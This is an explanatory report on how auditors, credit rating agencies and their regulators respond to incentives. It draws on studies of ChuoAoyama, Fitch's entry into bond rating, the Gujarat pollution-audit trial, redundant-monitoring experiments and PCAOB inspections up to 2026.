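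The share prices of ChuoAoyama's clients hardly reacted to any of this. Across three-day windows around 11 events, from Kanebo dropping its auditor in July 2004 to the suspension in May 2006, their average abnormal return was only −0.15% a day, which could just about be chance. *Stock market reactions to audit failure in Japan* (Numata and Takeda, 2010) found clearer losses using four of those dates, and smaller losses among clients of other big audit firms. If Kanebo made investors doubt Japanese audits in general, comparing ChuoAoyama's clients with the rest of the market hides part of the damage. Client departures are the better measure here anyway, because the auditor loses fees when a client leaves, not when the client's shares fall.

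### Ratings after Fitch's arrival

Moody's and Standard & Poor's long dominated the rating of American corporate bonds. Fitch issued fewer than one in ten ratings in the typical industry in 1997, and about a third by 2007. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used the fact that Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in transport. If competition affects how agencies behave, Moody's and Standard & Poor's ratings should have changed more in real estate than in transport.

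Becker and Milbourn found that more competition was associated with lower-quality ratings. When Fitch's market share was 14 percentage points higher, a typical difference in their data, the two older agencies' ratings were on average about a fifth of a step higher, equivalent to one company in five moving up a step, such as from A− to A. Comparing each company only with itself over time reduces the estimate to about one in nine. With more competition, ratings also became less closely related to the interest rates investors demanded.

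The most worrying result is that Standard & Poor's ratings predicted defaults less well where Fitch's share was high. Companies that Standard & Poor's rated below investment grade were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade in industries and years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. I would not put much weight on the exact ratios, since defaults made up only about 1% of some 18,700 yearly observations, but the direction agrees with the other results.

 

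The result does not appear to come from Fitch growing fastest in industries where defaults were hard to predict. If it did, companies' accounts should also have been less useful for predicting default in those industries, and they weren't. Fitch's growth also did not follow an industry's profits or borrowing. Companies could not have produced the result by hiding bad grades, because Moody's and Standard & Poor's rated practically every public corporate bond whether or not the issuer paid.

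Becker and Milbourn favor the explanation that competition reduced the future profits from a good reputation, which gave agencies less reason to protect it. The older agencies may also have been matching a more generous rival, since Fitch rated the same bonds about 0.2 steps higher on average. Either way, the two older agencies' ratings became less informative as investors gained a third opinion.

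The study covers only corporate bonds. Fitch was already a major rater of mortgage securities and CDOs, so that market had no similar change to examine. Results differ in other markets. Becker and Milbourn cite evidence that ratings of insurers improved when Standard & Poor's began to compete with the one existing agency, and that competition improves the work of securities analysts. Investors pay analysts indirectly, and analysts' short-term forecasts soon prove right or wrong, whereas a bond may not mature for 20 years.

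*Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that Standard & Poor's and Moody's rated government debt higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. Pressure from regulators weakened the tendency to inflate ratings to win business.

### When issuers began to pay

Standard & Poor's charged investors for its corporate bond ratings until July 1974, when it began to charge issuers. Moody's had made the same change four years earlier. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. When only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher. After Standard & Poor's switched, its ratings rose by about a fifth of a category on average and the difference disappeared. Because Moody's rated the same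 bonds throughout, a general improvement in companies' finances can't explain the change.

Ratings rose only for bonds that probably earned the agency higher fees, or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on a typical bond by about 0.1 percentage points, saving the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars.

But higher ratings are not necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) argues that issuers who pay an agency also tell it more. After the 1974 switch to issuer pay, issuer-paid ratings became relatively better at predicting default, and predicted it sooner. Companies with more optimistic ratings also went on to earn higher profits. The two studies agree that ratings rose but disagree about whether the old ones had been too low. Investors need accurate ratings, so the evidence on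 defaults makes it hard to treat the switch as proof that issuer pay corrupts ratings. The evidence also comes from a time when two agencies faced little competition and rated fairly simple bonds.

Mortgage securities are a harder test because a few large issuers brought the agencies a great deal of business. *Are All Ratings Created Equal?* (He, Qian and Strahan, 2012) found that in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, investors demanded higher yields on securities from large issuers than on similarly rated ones from small issuers. The large issuers' securities also lost more value later. This suggests that agencies favored their largest customers and that some investors suspected it. But the study can't observe motives, and the large issuers' loans may have been worse in ways the agencies honestly missed.

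### Auditors and their largest clients

Auditors do not seem to have favored large clients in the same way. Reynolds and Francis (2000), in *Does size matter?*, measured each client's size relative to the local office that audited it. They found no evidence that the five largest American audit firms were more lenient with clients that mattered more to an office. Francis (2000) told the SEC that auditors were "tougher" on these clients, allowing them less discretion over accruals and warning more often that they might not survive.

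The study attributes this result to the larger lawsuits an auditor risks with a large client. If so, the result shows that auditors had some reason to resist their best clients, but not that the reason was reputation. The result is also an average across clients, so Andersen's Houston office could have been unusually lenient with Enron without changing it much. A study like this also can't show what the same auditor would have done if someone else had chosen and paid it. A later trial in the Indian state of Gujarat tested that.

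### When failure costs a gatekeeper business

Few of ChuoAoyama's clients left because of publicity alone. Kanebo announced the full results of its fraud investigation in April 2005, before most Japanese companies held their annual meetings in June, yet hardly any client changed auditor that year. Most of those that eventually left did so between May and July 2006, after the regulator announced the suspension. Some may have been reacting to the previous autumn's arrests and waiting for the next annual meeting to leave, but the suspension was also the first official verdict on the whole firm.

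Other cases follow a similar pattern. Skinner and Srinivasan cite Clive Lennox's finding that British companies generally kept their auditors after audit failures between 1987 and 1994. They also cite Jan Barton's finding that 95% of the companies that left Andersen did so after its indictment. KPMG's German clients are a partial exception, since some left even though the press exposed ComROAD gradually.

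Clients also need another auditor to move to. The suspension made leaving ChuoAoyama easier, because most clients had to look for at least a temporary auditor. But there were only three other big firms, and the Japanese accountants' institute discouraged them from poaching. Of the 453 clients whose choices Skinner and Srinivasan could trace, 298 came back after the suspension, including 99 that had gone two months without any auditor. Skinner and Srinivasan concede that some of the others may have left because of the disruption rather than because they doubted the audits.

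Weak liability in Japan made the effect of reputation easier to see, because clients had little reason to value an auditor's ability to pay damages. It is not a third condition for reputation to work. In the United States, reputation and liability may both act as incentives at the same time.

Auditors must also expect to lose clients if that prospect is to keep them honest. Chuo, the larger of the two firms that merged to form ChuoAoyama, had already been involved in three accounting scandals, and earlier penalties for Japanese auditors had mostly been mild. Even in 2006 the financial community expected a modest fine. The partners who approved Kanebo's accounts therefore had little reason to expect their firm to lose a quarter of its clients. PwC's international leaders had much more to protect, and they gave up a large part of their Japanese business to protect it, but they did not sign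 Kanebo's accounts.

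## Experiments on auditors and on double checks

Experiments randomly assign companies to different kinds of auditor, so careful managers cannot sort themselves into one group, as they may have done in the Swedish studies of joint audits. The largest experiment on auditors, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), changed who chose and paid the people measuring factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Smaller laboratory experiments have tested whether people check less carefully when they believe somebody else is checking too.

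### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Since 1996, Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends the results to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. Taking all the measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000 rupees, so presumably many auditors skipped some of them.

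Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator and included all 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half of the plants to a new system for two years. Each of these plants got a randomly chosen auditor, who was paid a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these plants carried out backchecks, which are unannounced repeats of a sample of a checker's measurements. They repeated a fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors.

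Backchecking one visit in five is enough to make regular cheating risky. If an auditor invents readings on ten visits and the colleges choose which visits to repeat at random, there is an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of those ten.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also sent the colleges to a sample of plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this might happen. The auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for soot and dust from boiler chimneys, and that 73% were just within it (between 75% and 100% of the limit). The backchecks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

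Some of that gap may have come from advance notice rather than lying. Auditors arranged their visits ahead of time, so a plant could switch on its cleaning equipment for the day, whereas the backchecks were unannounced. But advance notice probably does not explain all of it, because a plant cannot control its emissions precisely enough to land just under the limit so often, and auditors under the new system also gave notice.

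Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. Over the whole trial, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant that had not chosen or paid it, so the improvement did not come simply from attracting better auditors. These firms could measure and report pollution honestly, and did so far more often when they had a reason to.

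### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

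The way the regulator punished violations explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity less than 10% of the time when its inspectors found a plant slightly over a limit, but more than 70% of the time when a plant exceeded the limit tenfold. Only plants far over the limit therefore had much reason to fear an honest audit.

The size of the fall depends partly on a few old-system plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping, because these plants had poor records and their other readings were high too. The evidence that auditors became more honest is much stronger than the evidence on how much cleaner the plants became.

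The researchers also had recently retired staff of the regulator double inspections at some plants from two a year to four, according to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the trial's funder. The plants received more citations, but in the preliminary results their pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which could be chance. The estimate is too imprecise to show that extra inspections worked less well than better audits, but the result does show that finding more violations need not change much when several steps remain before punishment.

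### Four changes at once

The new system introduced random assignment of auditors, central payment and backchecks together at every plant it covered, and added pay for accuracy in the second year. The trial shows that the package worked, but not which parts were necessary. Testing every combination of the four changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each to measure the effects reliably.

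Duflo and colleagues also doubted that the parts of the package would work alone. An auditor paid a higher fee could still invent the readings. With backchecks alone, plants could still choose auditors known for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring. This matters to anyone who wants to copy just one part, for example by assigning evaluators to AI companies centrally.

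There are some clues about the effects of the new system's separate parts. Reported pollution at plants in the new system drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus for accuracy began. But the researchers introduced the bonus for all these auditors at once, and also showed each of them how accurate their first-year readings had been, so either the money or the feedback could have caused the jump. There is also tentative evidence that a recent backcheck made auditors more accurate at plants under the old system, where they had not expected one.

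The trial mainly tests what happens when the client pays, and provides little evidence about free-riding. Each plant had one auditor under either system, so the auditor had no colleague to leave the work to. The backchecks added a second checker, but that checker would expose an auditor who skipped the work rather than make up for it. Backchecks also achieve much the same thing as Rahman's restaurant owner secretly taking money from the till. Pollution varies enough that an auditor can't guess what a backcheck will find, so nobody has to plant an error.

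### Monitoring alongside a partner

When people put less effort into a shared task than they would alone, psychologists call it social loafing. To measure it in safety work, researchers at the Technical University of Berlin built a computer simulation of a chemical plant's control room. Participants do several jobs at once, including checking an automatic control system's decisions against the raw data.

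Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, gave this task to 36 people. Some believed they were the only monitor, while others believed that the person at the next workstation was checking the same decisions and that only the pair's joint result counted. Those working alone fully checked 112 of 144 decisions on average, and those with a partner checked 85. A pair covered 125 decisions, counting every one that either partner had checked, but the difference between this and the 112 checked by a person working alone could have been due to chance.

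If both partners had worked as hard as people did alone, and had chosen independently which decisions to check, each pair would have covered about 137. Loafing therefore removed roughly half of the benefit of a second person. The gap also tended to widen over the 48-minute session, as lone monitors checked slightly more and paired monitors slightly less. However, the automatic system never made a mistake, so the experiment measured effort but not how many errors people would catch.

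In two further experiments, Cymek (2018, *Redundant Automation Monitoring*) did measure errors caught. People who shared the job and expected only a team score found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs did no better than one person. A drop of that size can cancel most of the benefit of a partner when the lone monitor is already good. If someone working alone catches 80% of failures, a 25% drop means each partner catches 60%, and two partners with independent errors together catch 84%. The pair would do worse than one person only if a lone monitor caught more than about 89%.

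Participants largely stopped loafing when they expected individual feedback. They then checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than individuals. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel had already found a similar effect with 46 participants in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013). These results agree with the models in which checkers work harder if each has a separate stake in the result. Individual feedback also costs much less than making every checker liable for the whole loss.

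### Seeing the other checker's answer

Checkers often work one after another, and the second may know what the first concluded. The second then has reason to relax, both because someone has already done the work and because they seem to have done it well.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to look for defects in pictures of circuit boards. Half were told that a robot had inspected the boards first, and saw red marks around the defects it had supposedly found. The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. On average, students working alone found 4.2 of those five, while those following the robot found 3.3.

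The students who followed the robot spent as long on each picture as the others and uncovered about as much of it. They also said they had tried hard and felt responsible. The researchers suggest that these students were looking without really seeing. If so, free-riding can leave no trace in timesheets, and a regulator that counts audit hours could conclude that two firms are both working properly when one has stopped paying attention.

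The evidence for this is thin, though. The reported result is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which can detect a decline but not an improvement. In a two-sided test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be about 7%. The second check was still useful. The robot alone would have missed five of the 96 defects, and the students reduced that to fewer than two. Students working alone missed about a fifth of all defects.

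*Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) provides the best evidence that a second check can still work despite some loafing. Participants searched 320 noisy pictures, made to resemble breast X-rays, for a few hidden letters. In one experiment (60 people), the second inspector did not see the first one's answers. In the other (57 people), the second inspector saw marks from a supposed partner who was very reliable until the last quarter of the session and then marked nothing.

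| Experiment | What the researchers counted | Working alone | Each person with a partner | Pair together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Decisions fully checked, out of 144 | 112 | 85 | 125 |
| Circuit boards | Defects found, out of 5 the robot missed | 4.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| X-rays, answers hidden | Letters found, out of 9 | 3.6 | First 4.5, second 4.1 | 6.4 |
| X-rays, answers visible | Letters found, out of 9 | 3.2 | First 4.0, second 3.1 | 6.1 |

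When the answers were hidden, neither inspector loafed. Pairs found 71% of the letters, slightly more than the 65% expected from two people working alone with independent errors. When the answers were visible, the second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each picture and the first inspectors spent 8.9. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which did not differ significantly from either. The first inspectors may have worked harder because they knew that a partner would see their marks. In both experiments, pairs found far more letters than individuals but also raised more false alarms.

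These results are more encouraging than those from the chemical plant, perhaps because the participants had only one task. Monitors with several tasks can spend the time they save on another. In earlier multitask experiments reviewed by Cymek, second checkers checked much less when they could see a reliable partner's answers, but not when the answers were hidden. In a study of document checking, people spent less time and missed more errors when they followed a highly reliable reviewer, but not when they followed a less reliable one.

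### Double checks in hospitals

In a hospital double check, a nurse may work out a drug dose without seeing a colleague's figure, or may be asked to confirm a figure the colleague has already reached. In the second case, the nurse can agree without redoing the calculation.

The interview studies that Cymek cites describe hospital staff feeling less responsible when a colleague also checks a dose, skipping the second check when short of time, and deferring to senior colleagues. Deference differs from free-riding because a nurse who defers may repeat the whole calculation, get a different answer and still accept the doctor's. The interviews show how double checks can fail, but not how many wrong doses get through as a result.

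In breast cancer screening, two radiologists often read the same X-rays. Cymek reports that some studies found this detected slightly more cancers than a single reader, one found no improvement, and another found that the extra false alarms outweighed the extra cancers detected. A comparison of readers who could and could not see a colleague's diagnosis found that hiding it slightly increased both cancer detection and false alarms. None of these studies measured effort directly, so few of them show whether the second reader tried less hard.

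### Senior auditors under three kinds of review

Professional auditors have training and a career to protect, so they might not relax when someone else is also checking. Hoos, Pruijssers and Lander (2019), in *Who's Watching?*, tested this with 47 senior auditors and partners from one Big Four firm. Each judged whether it was reasonable to assume a company would stay in business. Some were told the case was part of a joint audit, others that a colleague inside their firm would review their work, and others that nobody would review it.

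Auditors in the joint audit group were the least skeptical. Higher scores meant less skepticism, and among the 33 participants who correctly answered questions about the set-up, the average was 3.14 for a joint audit, 2.11 for no review and 1.23 for internal review. Participants in all three groups felt similarly accountable, although the European Commission had expected joint audits to make auditors more skeptical by making them answer to more people. The researchers also found no difference in how the groups reached their judgments.

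Free-riding could explain the result, since an auditor who expects another firm to share the decision may feel less need to object. However, each group had only about 16 people, and 14 of the 47 got the questions about the set-up wrong. The Big Four generally oppose joint audits, and their staff may approach them differently from staff at smaller firms. Less skepticism can also be correct, because a company that looks weak may survive. The experiment points the opposite way from the recent French evidence on going-concern warnings.

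### From the laboratory to professional firms

The Gujarat auditors were professionals selling a real service, so that trial is a better guide to audit firms than an experiment on students working for an hour. But pollution is unusually easy to backcheck, because another engineer can take the same measurement at the same outlet a few days later. Some parts of a financial audit are also easy to backcheck. Asking OCBC Bank directly about Wirecard's escrow accounts would have been a simple and decisive test. A second expert would have had more trouble showing that Enron's estimate of gas prices in ten years' time was wrong, or that an agency had set the correlation between mortgage defaults too low, because two honest experts could disagree about either.

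Random assignment would also cost more in financial auditing, because a new auditor needs time to learn a large company's business. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year in such cases. They add that big audit firms may have more reputation to protect than Gujarat's small ones. The old system in Gujarat was also so bad that there was a lot of room for improvement. Two years may have been too short for auditors and backcheckers to start colluding, the weakness Kofman and Lawarrée identified in schemes where one supervisor exposes another.

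The laboratory studies apply less directly to professionals. The participants had no client to please and no lawsuit to fear, and most had never done the job before. Fear of a lawsuit should make professionals more careful than students. But students observed for an hour may work more carefully than a professional in the third month of an audit, and professionals usually have several tasks competing for their time, as in the chemical plant experiments.

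Gatekeepers also tend to see one another's answers, as the rating agencies saw Enron's audited accounts. Those answers are usually right, so a rating agency's experience with auditors is much like the circuit board inspectors' experience with the robot before it missed its first defect.

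## Effects of Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and aimed it mainly at auditors. It passed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, after the mortgage crisis, one part of which covers credit rating agencies.

The effects of both laws are hard to measure because most of the affected companies and gatekeepers had to comply at about the same time. If accounts became more reliable after 2002, the reason might have been Sarbanes-Oxley, the recent collapse of Andersen, or demands for more proof from investors who had lost money. The most useful studies therefore look for companies that had to comply with a provision earlier than others, or never had to.

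### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

| Defect before 2002 | Provision |
|---|---|
| Audit firms reviewed one another's work | The PCAOB, a new board under the SEC, inspects audit firms and can fine or bar them |
| Andersen earned more from advising Enron than from auditing it | Auditors may not sell most kinds of consulting to companies they audit |
| One partner could handle the same client for many years | The lead partner must hand over after five years |
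| Managers often chose the auditor who checked them | A committee of independent directors hires and pays the auditor |
| Few auditors reported on a company's internal controls | Managers must assess the controls, and at larger companies the auditor must give an opinion on them |

Internal controls are the procedures that keep a company's accounts accurate, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment.

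Sarbanes-Oxley did little about rating agencies beyond ordering the SEC to study them. A few months later, the staff of the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs recommended closer oversight, but the SEC did not gain real authority over the agencies until 2006.

Researchers have studied PCAOB inspections more closely than any other part of Sarbanes-Oxley. The board inspects a firm every year if it audits more than 100 listed companies, and every three years if it audits fewer. *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (Shroff, 2015) describes the procedure. Inspectors pick a sample of audits, favoring risky ones, then read the working papers and question the people who did the work. They also examine how the firm pays and promotes its partners.

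Inspectors read the auditor's file rather than repeat the audit, and they do not normally count the client's stock or write to its bank. They can catch an auditor who skipped a test but are less likely to catch a fraud that fooled an auditor who did every test. In Gujarat, by contrast, the backcheckers remeasured the pollution themselves.

### Studies of inspection

One early effect of Sarbanes-Oxley was to drive weak audit firms out of the market. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, studied more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the law passed. These firms had been worse auditors than those that stayed, and the auditors who replaced them were more willing to warn that a client might not survive.

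It was harder to show that inspections improved the firms that remained, because every American auditor of listed companies faces them, leaving no uninspected group for comparison. DeFond and Lennox (2017), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, instead used differences in what the inspectors found. From 2005 to 2009, auditors had issued fewer and fewer adverse opinions on internal controls, and the SEC suspected that they were missing serious weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox's 2015 draft cites some evidence for this, a study in which only 32% of companies that later corrected their accounts had disclosed a related weakness at the time. In 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to concentrate on this part of the audit.

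DeFond and Lennox calculated the share of each firm's inspected audits that had a deficiency in the work on internal controls, then checked whether the firm changed its behavior after the inspectors reported. Their method controls for permanent differences between firms and for changes that affected all firms in the same year. A firm with a high deficiency rate (at the 90th percentile) went on to issue adverse opinions to 5.2% of its clients, compared with 2.0% for a firm with a low rate (at the 10th percentile).

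Three results suggest that auditors checked harder, rather than simply criticizing more companies out of fear. The extra adverse opinions went to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time. Audit fees rose, which suggests more work, although the increase was statistically significant only for the audit firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. Firms that issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection reports afterward, so they had little to gain by issuing them for show.

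A bad inspection hurts the pay and promotion prospects of the people who did the audit. This gives them a stake in their own work, much as individual feedback did in the chemical plant experiments. Inspections probably do not work by driving clients away from audit firms. DeFond and Lennox cite earlier evidence that American audit firms lose few clients after a bad report, and interviews in which auditors said clients took little interest in the details.

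### Auditors that the board could not inspect

Foreign companies that sell shares in the United States provide a cleaner comparison. The PCAOB is supposed to inspect their auditors too, but some governments, including China's for many years, blocked it. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the board could inspect with auditors it could not. The two groups had looked alike before inspections began. Afterward, auditors open to inspection warned more often that clients might fail and reported more weaknesses in internal controls, and their clients managed their earnings less. The difference appeared whether or not the auditor's home country had its own audit regulator.

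Governments did not choose at random whether to admit American inspectors, and something else in those countries could have changed at the same time. But another change could explain the result only if it began to matter once inspections started, so this is a stronger test than comparing American audits before and after 2002.

Shroff studied foreign companies that had no obligations to the SEC. Some shared an auditor with a company listed in America, so the PCAOB had inspected their auditor for reasons unrelated to them. Shroff matched them with similar companies in the same country whose auditors had no American-listed clients. In the 2015 draft, the inspected auditors' clients had better accounts soon after the inspection, but they did not borrow or invest more until the PCAOB published its report, on average more than two years later, apparently because lenders needed to know that the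 auditor had been inspected.

*Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff, 2019) finds that when an auditor received an inspection report with no deficiencies, its clients raised extra capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $1 billion in assets, that is about $14 million more capital and $5 million more investment. The effects were larger in countries without a regulator that inspected auditors, so an American company would probably gain less.

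Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that American companies' share prices responded more strongly to unexpected profits after the PCAOB inspected the companies' auditors. Prices should move further on such news if investors trust the figures. Gipper and colleagues first compared American companies with foreign companies listed in America, whose auditors the PCAOB had not yet inspected. They then used only small American auditors, which the PCAOB inspected at different times over three years.

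This design addresses several rival explanations. The result did not depend on former Andersen clients, so it was probably not a rebound from that firm's scandal. It was stronger among companies exempt from the audit of internal controls, so that requirement cannot explain it either. But greater trust does not prove greater accuracy, and Gipper and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the benefits exceeded the costs. Of the three researchers, Gipper held a PCAOB research fellowship and Leuz was an economic adviser to the board. DeFond and Lennox, who had no PCAOB funding, reached a similarly favorable conclusion using a different method.

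### Consulting, rotation and internal controls

The evidence for the other provisions is weaker or less favorable. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?* (2002), DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam found that auditors who earned more from consulting were no less likely to warn that a client might fail, even though consulting fees had looked like an obvious cause of Andersen's failure. As with the research on large clients, an average like this could hide a few badly compromised audits, so the consulting ban may have prevented another Enron without the statistics showing it.

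Partner rotation is meant to bring a new perspective to the audit. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2021), in *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, found no evidence that audits got worse over a partner's term and little evidence that they improved under a new partner. A new partner from the same firm is unlikely to correct a blind spot shared with the previous one.

American companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares could postpone the audit of internal controls, so Iliev (2010), in *The Effect of SOX Section 404*, could compare companies on either side of that threshold. Those that had to comply reported their earnings more cautiously, but they also paid much more for audits, and small companies lost market value on balance. The PCAOB replaced its first, very expensive standard for these audits in 2007, and Dodd-Frank later permanently exempted the smallest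 companies from them.

Coates and Srinivasan (2014) reviewed more than 120 papers in *SOX after Ten Years*. They concluded that financial reporting seemed to have improved since 2002, but that the evidence that the law was responsible was weak. Costs had been heavy at first, particularly for small companies, and had then fallen. They found no basis for saying whether the law had done more good than harm. Most of the papers evaluated the law as a whole, whereas the later studies of inspection could isolate one provision.

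### KPMG and the stolen inspection lists

Inspecting a sample keeps auditors careful only if they don't know which audits are in the sample. KPMG had been doing badly in inspections when it hired a PCAOB employee in 2015. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, another PCAOB employee, who wanted a job at KPMG, leaked more lists. Senior KPMG partners used this information to have the selected audits reviewed again before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in 2017, after a KPMG partner reported it internally and the firm told the authorities.

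KPMG paid the SEC $50 million in 2019 to settle two matters, the leak and cheating by its staff on training exams. A jury found two people involved in the leak guilty of wire fraud, but the convictions did not stand because the secret list was not property under the wire fraud law, Going Concern reported.

The leak shows how a firm can improve its inspection results while leaving most of its audits unchanged. Predictable inspections can have the same effect without any theft. *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort and Financial Reporting Quality* studied audit firms' reviews of their own teams. Teams could often guess which audits would be picked and concentrated their effort on those. After a good review, their effort returned to its earlier level, but after a bad one they worked harder on that client in later years. Predictable inspections still improved the audits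 they covered, at least a little, but a good result was weaker evidence about the rest of the firm's work.

### Why did deficiencies fall in 2025?

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits in which the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In August 2026 the board published its inspection results for the six largest firms. The figures below come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

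| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |

For the Big Four together, the deficiency rate fell from 26% to 20% and then to 8% in 2025. This fall followed a sharp rise from 12% in 2020, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. A deficiency doesn't mean that the accounts were wrong, since an auditor can fail to gather enough evidence for figures that are correct, as the PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte.

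EY credits its improvement to $1 billion of spending on technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) suggests instead that the inspectors, or the officials above them, became more lenient. If the earlier trend had continued, the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been between 14% and 17%. The article puts the chance of a drop as large as the actual one through luck alone at about 1 in 14,000. When results improved the year before, the board published a staff study explaining why, but this time it did not. The four reports are also dated up to nine weeks apart, which could mean that some firms challenged findings and got them removed.

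That last step is speculative, because the law keeps the whole process secret. The calculation also rules out only chance as an explanation. Inspectors choose most audits by risk, so the rate could fall if they chose easier ones, even if auditors were just as careful as before and inspectors just as strict.

The PCAOB still found deficiencies in a third of the audits it inspected at BDO and Grant Thornton. It also found them in 66% of the audits of brokerage firms, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). If leniency explains the Big Four's results, the PCAOB was not equally lenient with all firms. The audit committees of the Big Four's clients could find out more, since the firms are allowed to show them draft findings, including any that were later dropped.

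Other critics think the inspectors had been too strict. Christina Ho, a former member of the board, argues that inspectors care more about paperwork than about whether audits catch serious problems. Her main evidence, according to Gibson Dunn's *Accounting Firm Quarterly Update Q2 2026* (2026), is that deficiency rates rose over a decade in which companies corrected their accounts less often. That is a fair challenge to deficiency rates as a measure of audit quality. But inspections could have helped to reduce the number of corrections, and the number of corrections also leaves out errors that nobody found.

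### The board's money and legal position in 2026

Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, so the audit firms it inspects do not control its income. The SEC, which does control it, approved a budget of $362 million for 2026, 9.4% less than the year before, and cut the chair's pay by 52%, CFO Dive reported. In November 2026 the board approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, subject to the SEC's consent (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

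The SEC also appoints the board's members, and since a 2010 Supreme Court ruling it has been able to dismiss them without good cause. Under the second Trump administration, it has replaced all but one of them. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases that year, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

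In mid-2026 the board also proposed relaxing its new rules on how audit firms control the quality of their own work. One change would end the requirement that the largest firms give an outsider a role in overseeing that quality control. Since July, the board's staff have generally left the audit client's name out of settled cases unless the client's problems are already public, which makes it harder for investors to tell which accounts to doubt.

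Courts could further limit the PCAOB. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people the SEC accuses of fraud have a right to a jury trial if the agency seeks a fine. The SEC can take such cases to federal court instead of its own judges, but the PCAOB cannot, as Bloomberg Government's *Audit Watchdog’s Future at Risk After Supreme Court’s SEC Ruling* (2024) explains. If the same principle applies to the PCAOB, it may be unable to fine anyone who contests the case.

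Three anonymous auditors have sued on these grounds, Flook reports in *After Jarkesy, three auditor suits test the PCAOB's enforcement powers*. One of the suits also challenges the board's funding and the way its members hold office, so it could threaten inspections as well as fines. In June 2026 an appeals court decided only that the accountant in that suit could not stay anonymous, King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court has since narrowed the question a little. In a case about telephone companies, it held that the right to a jury limits an agency's order to pay only if the order is binding, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The Court did not say how to tell which other proceedings belong before a jury.

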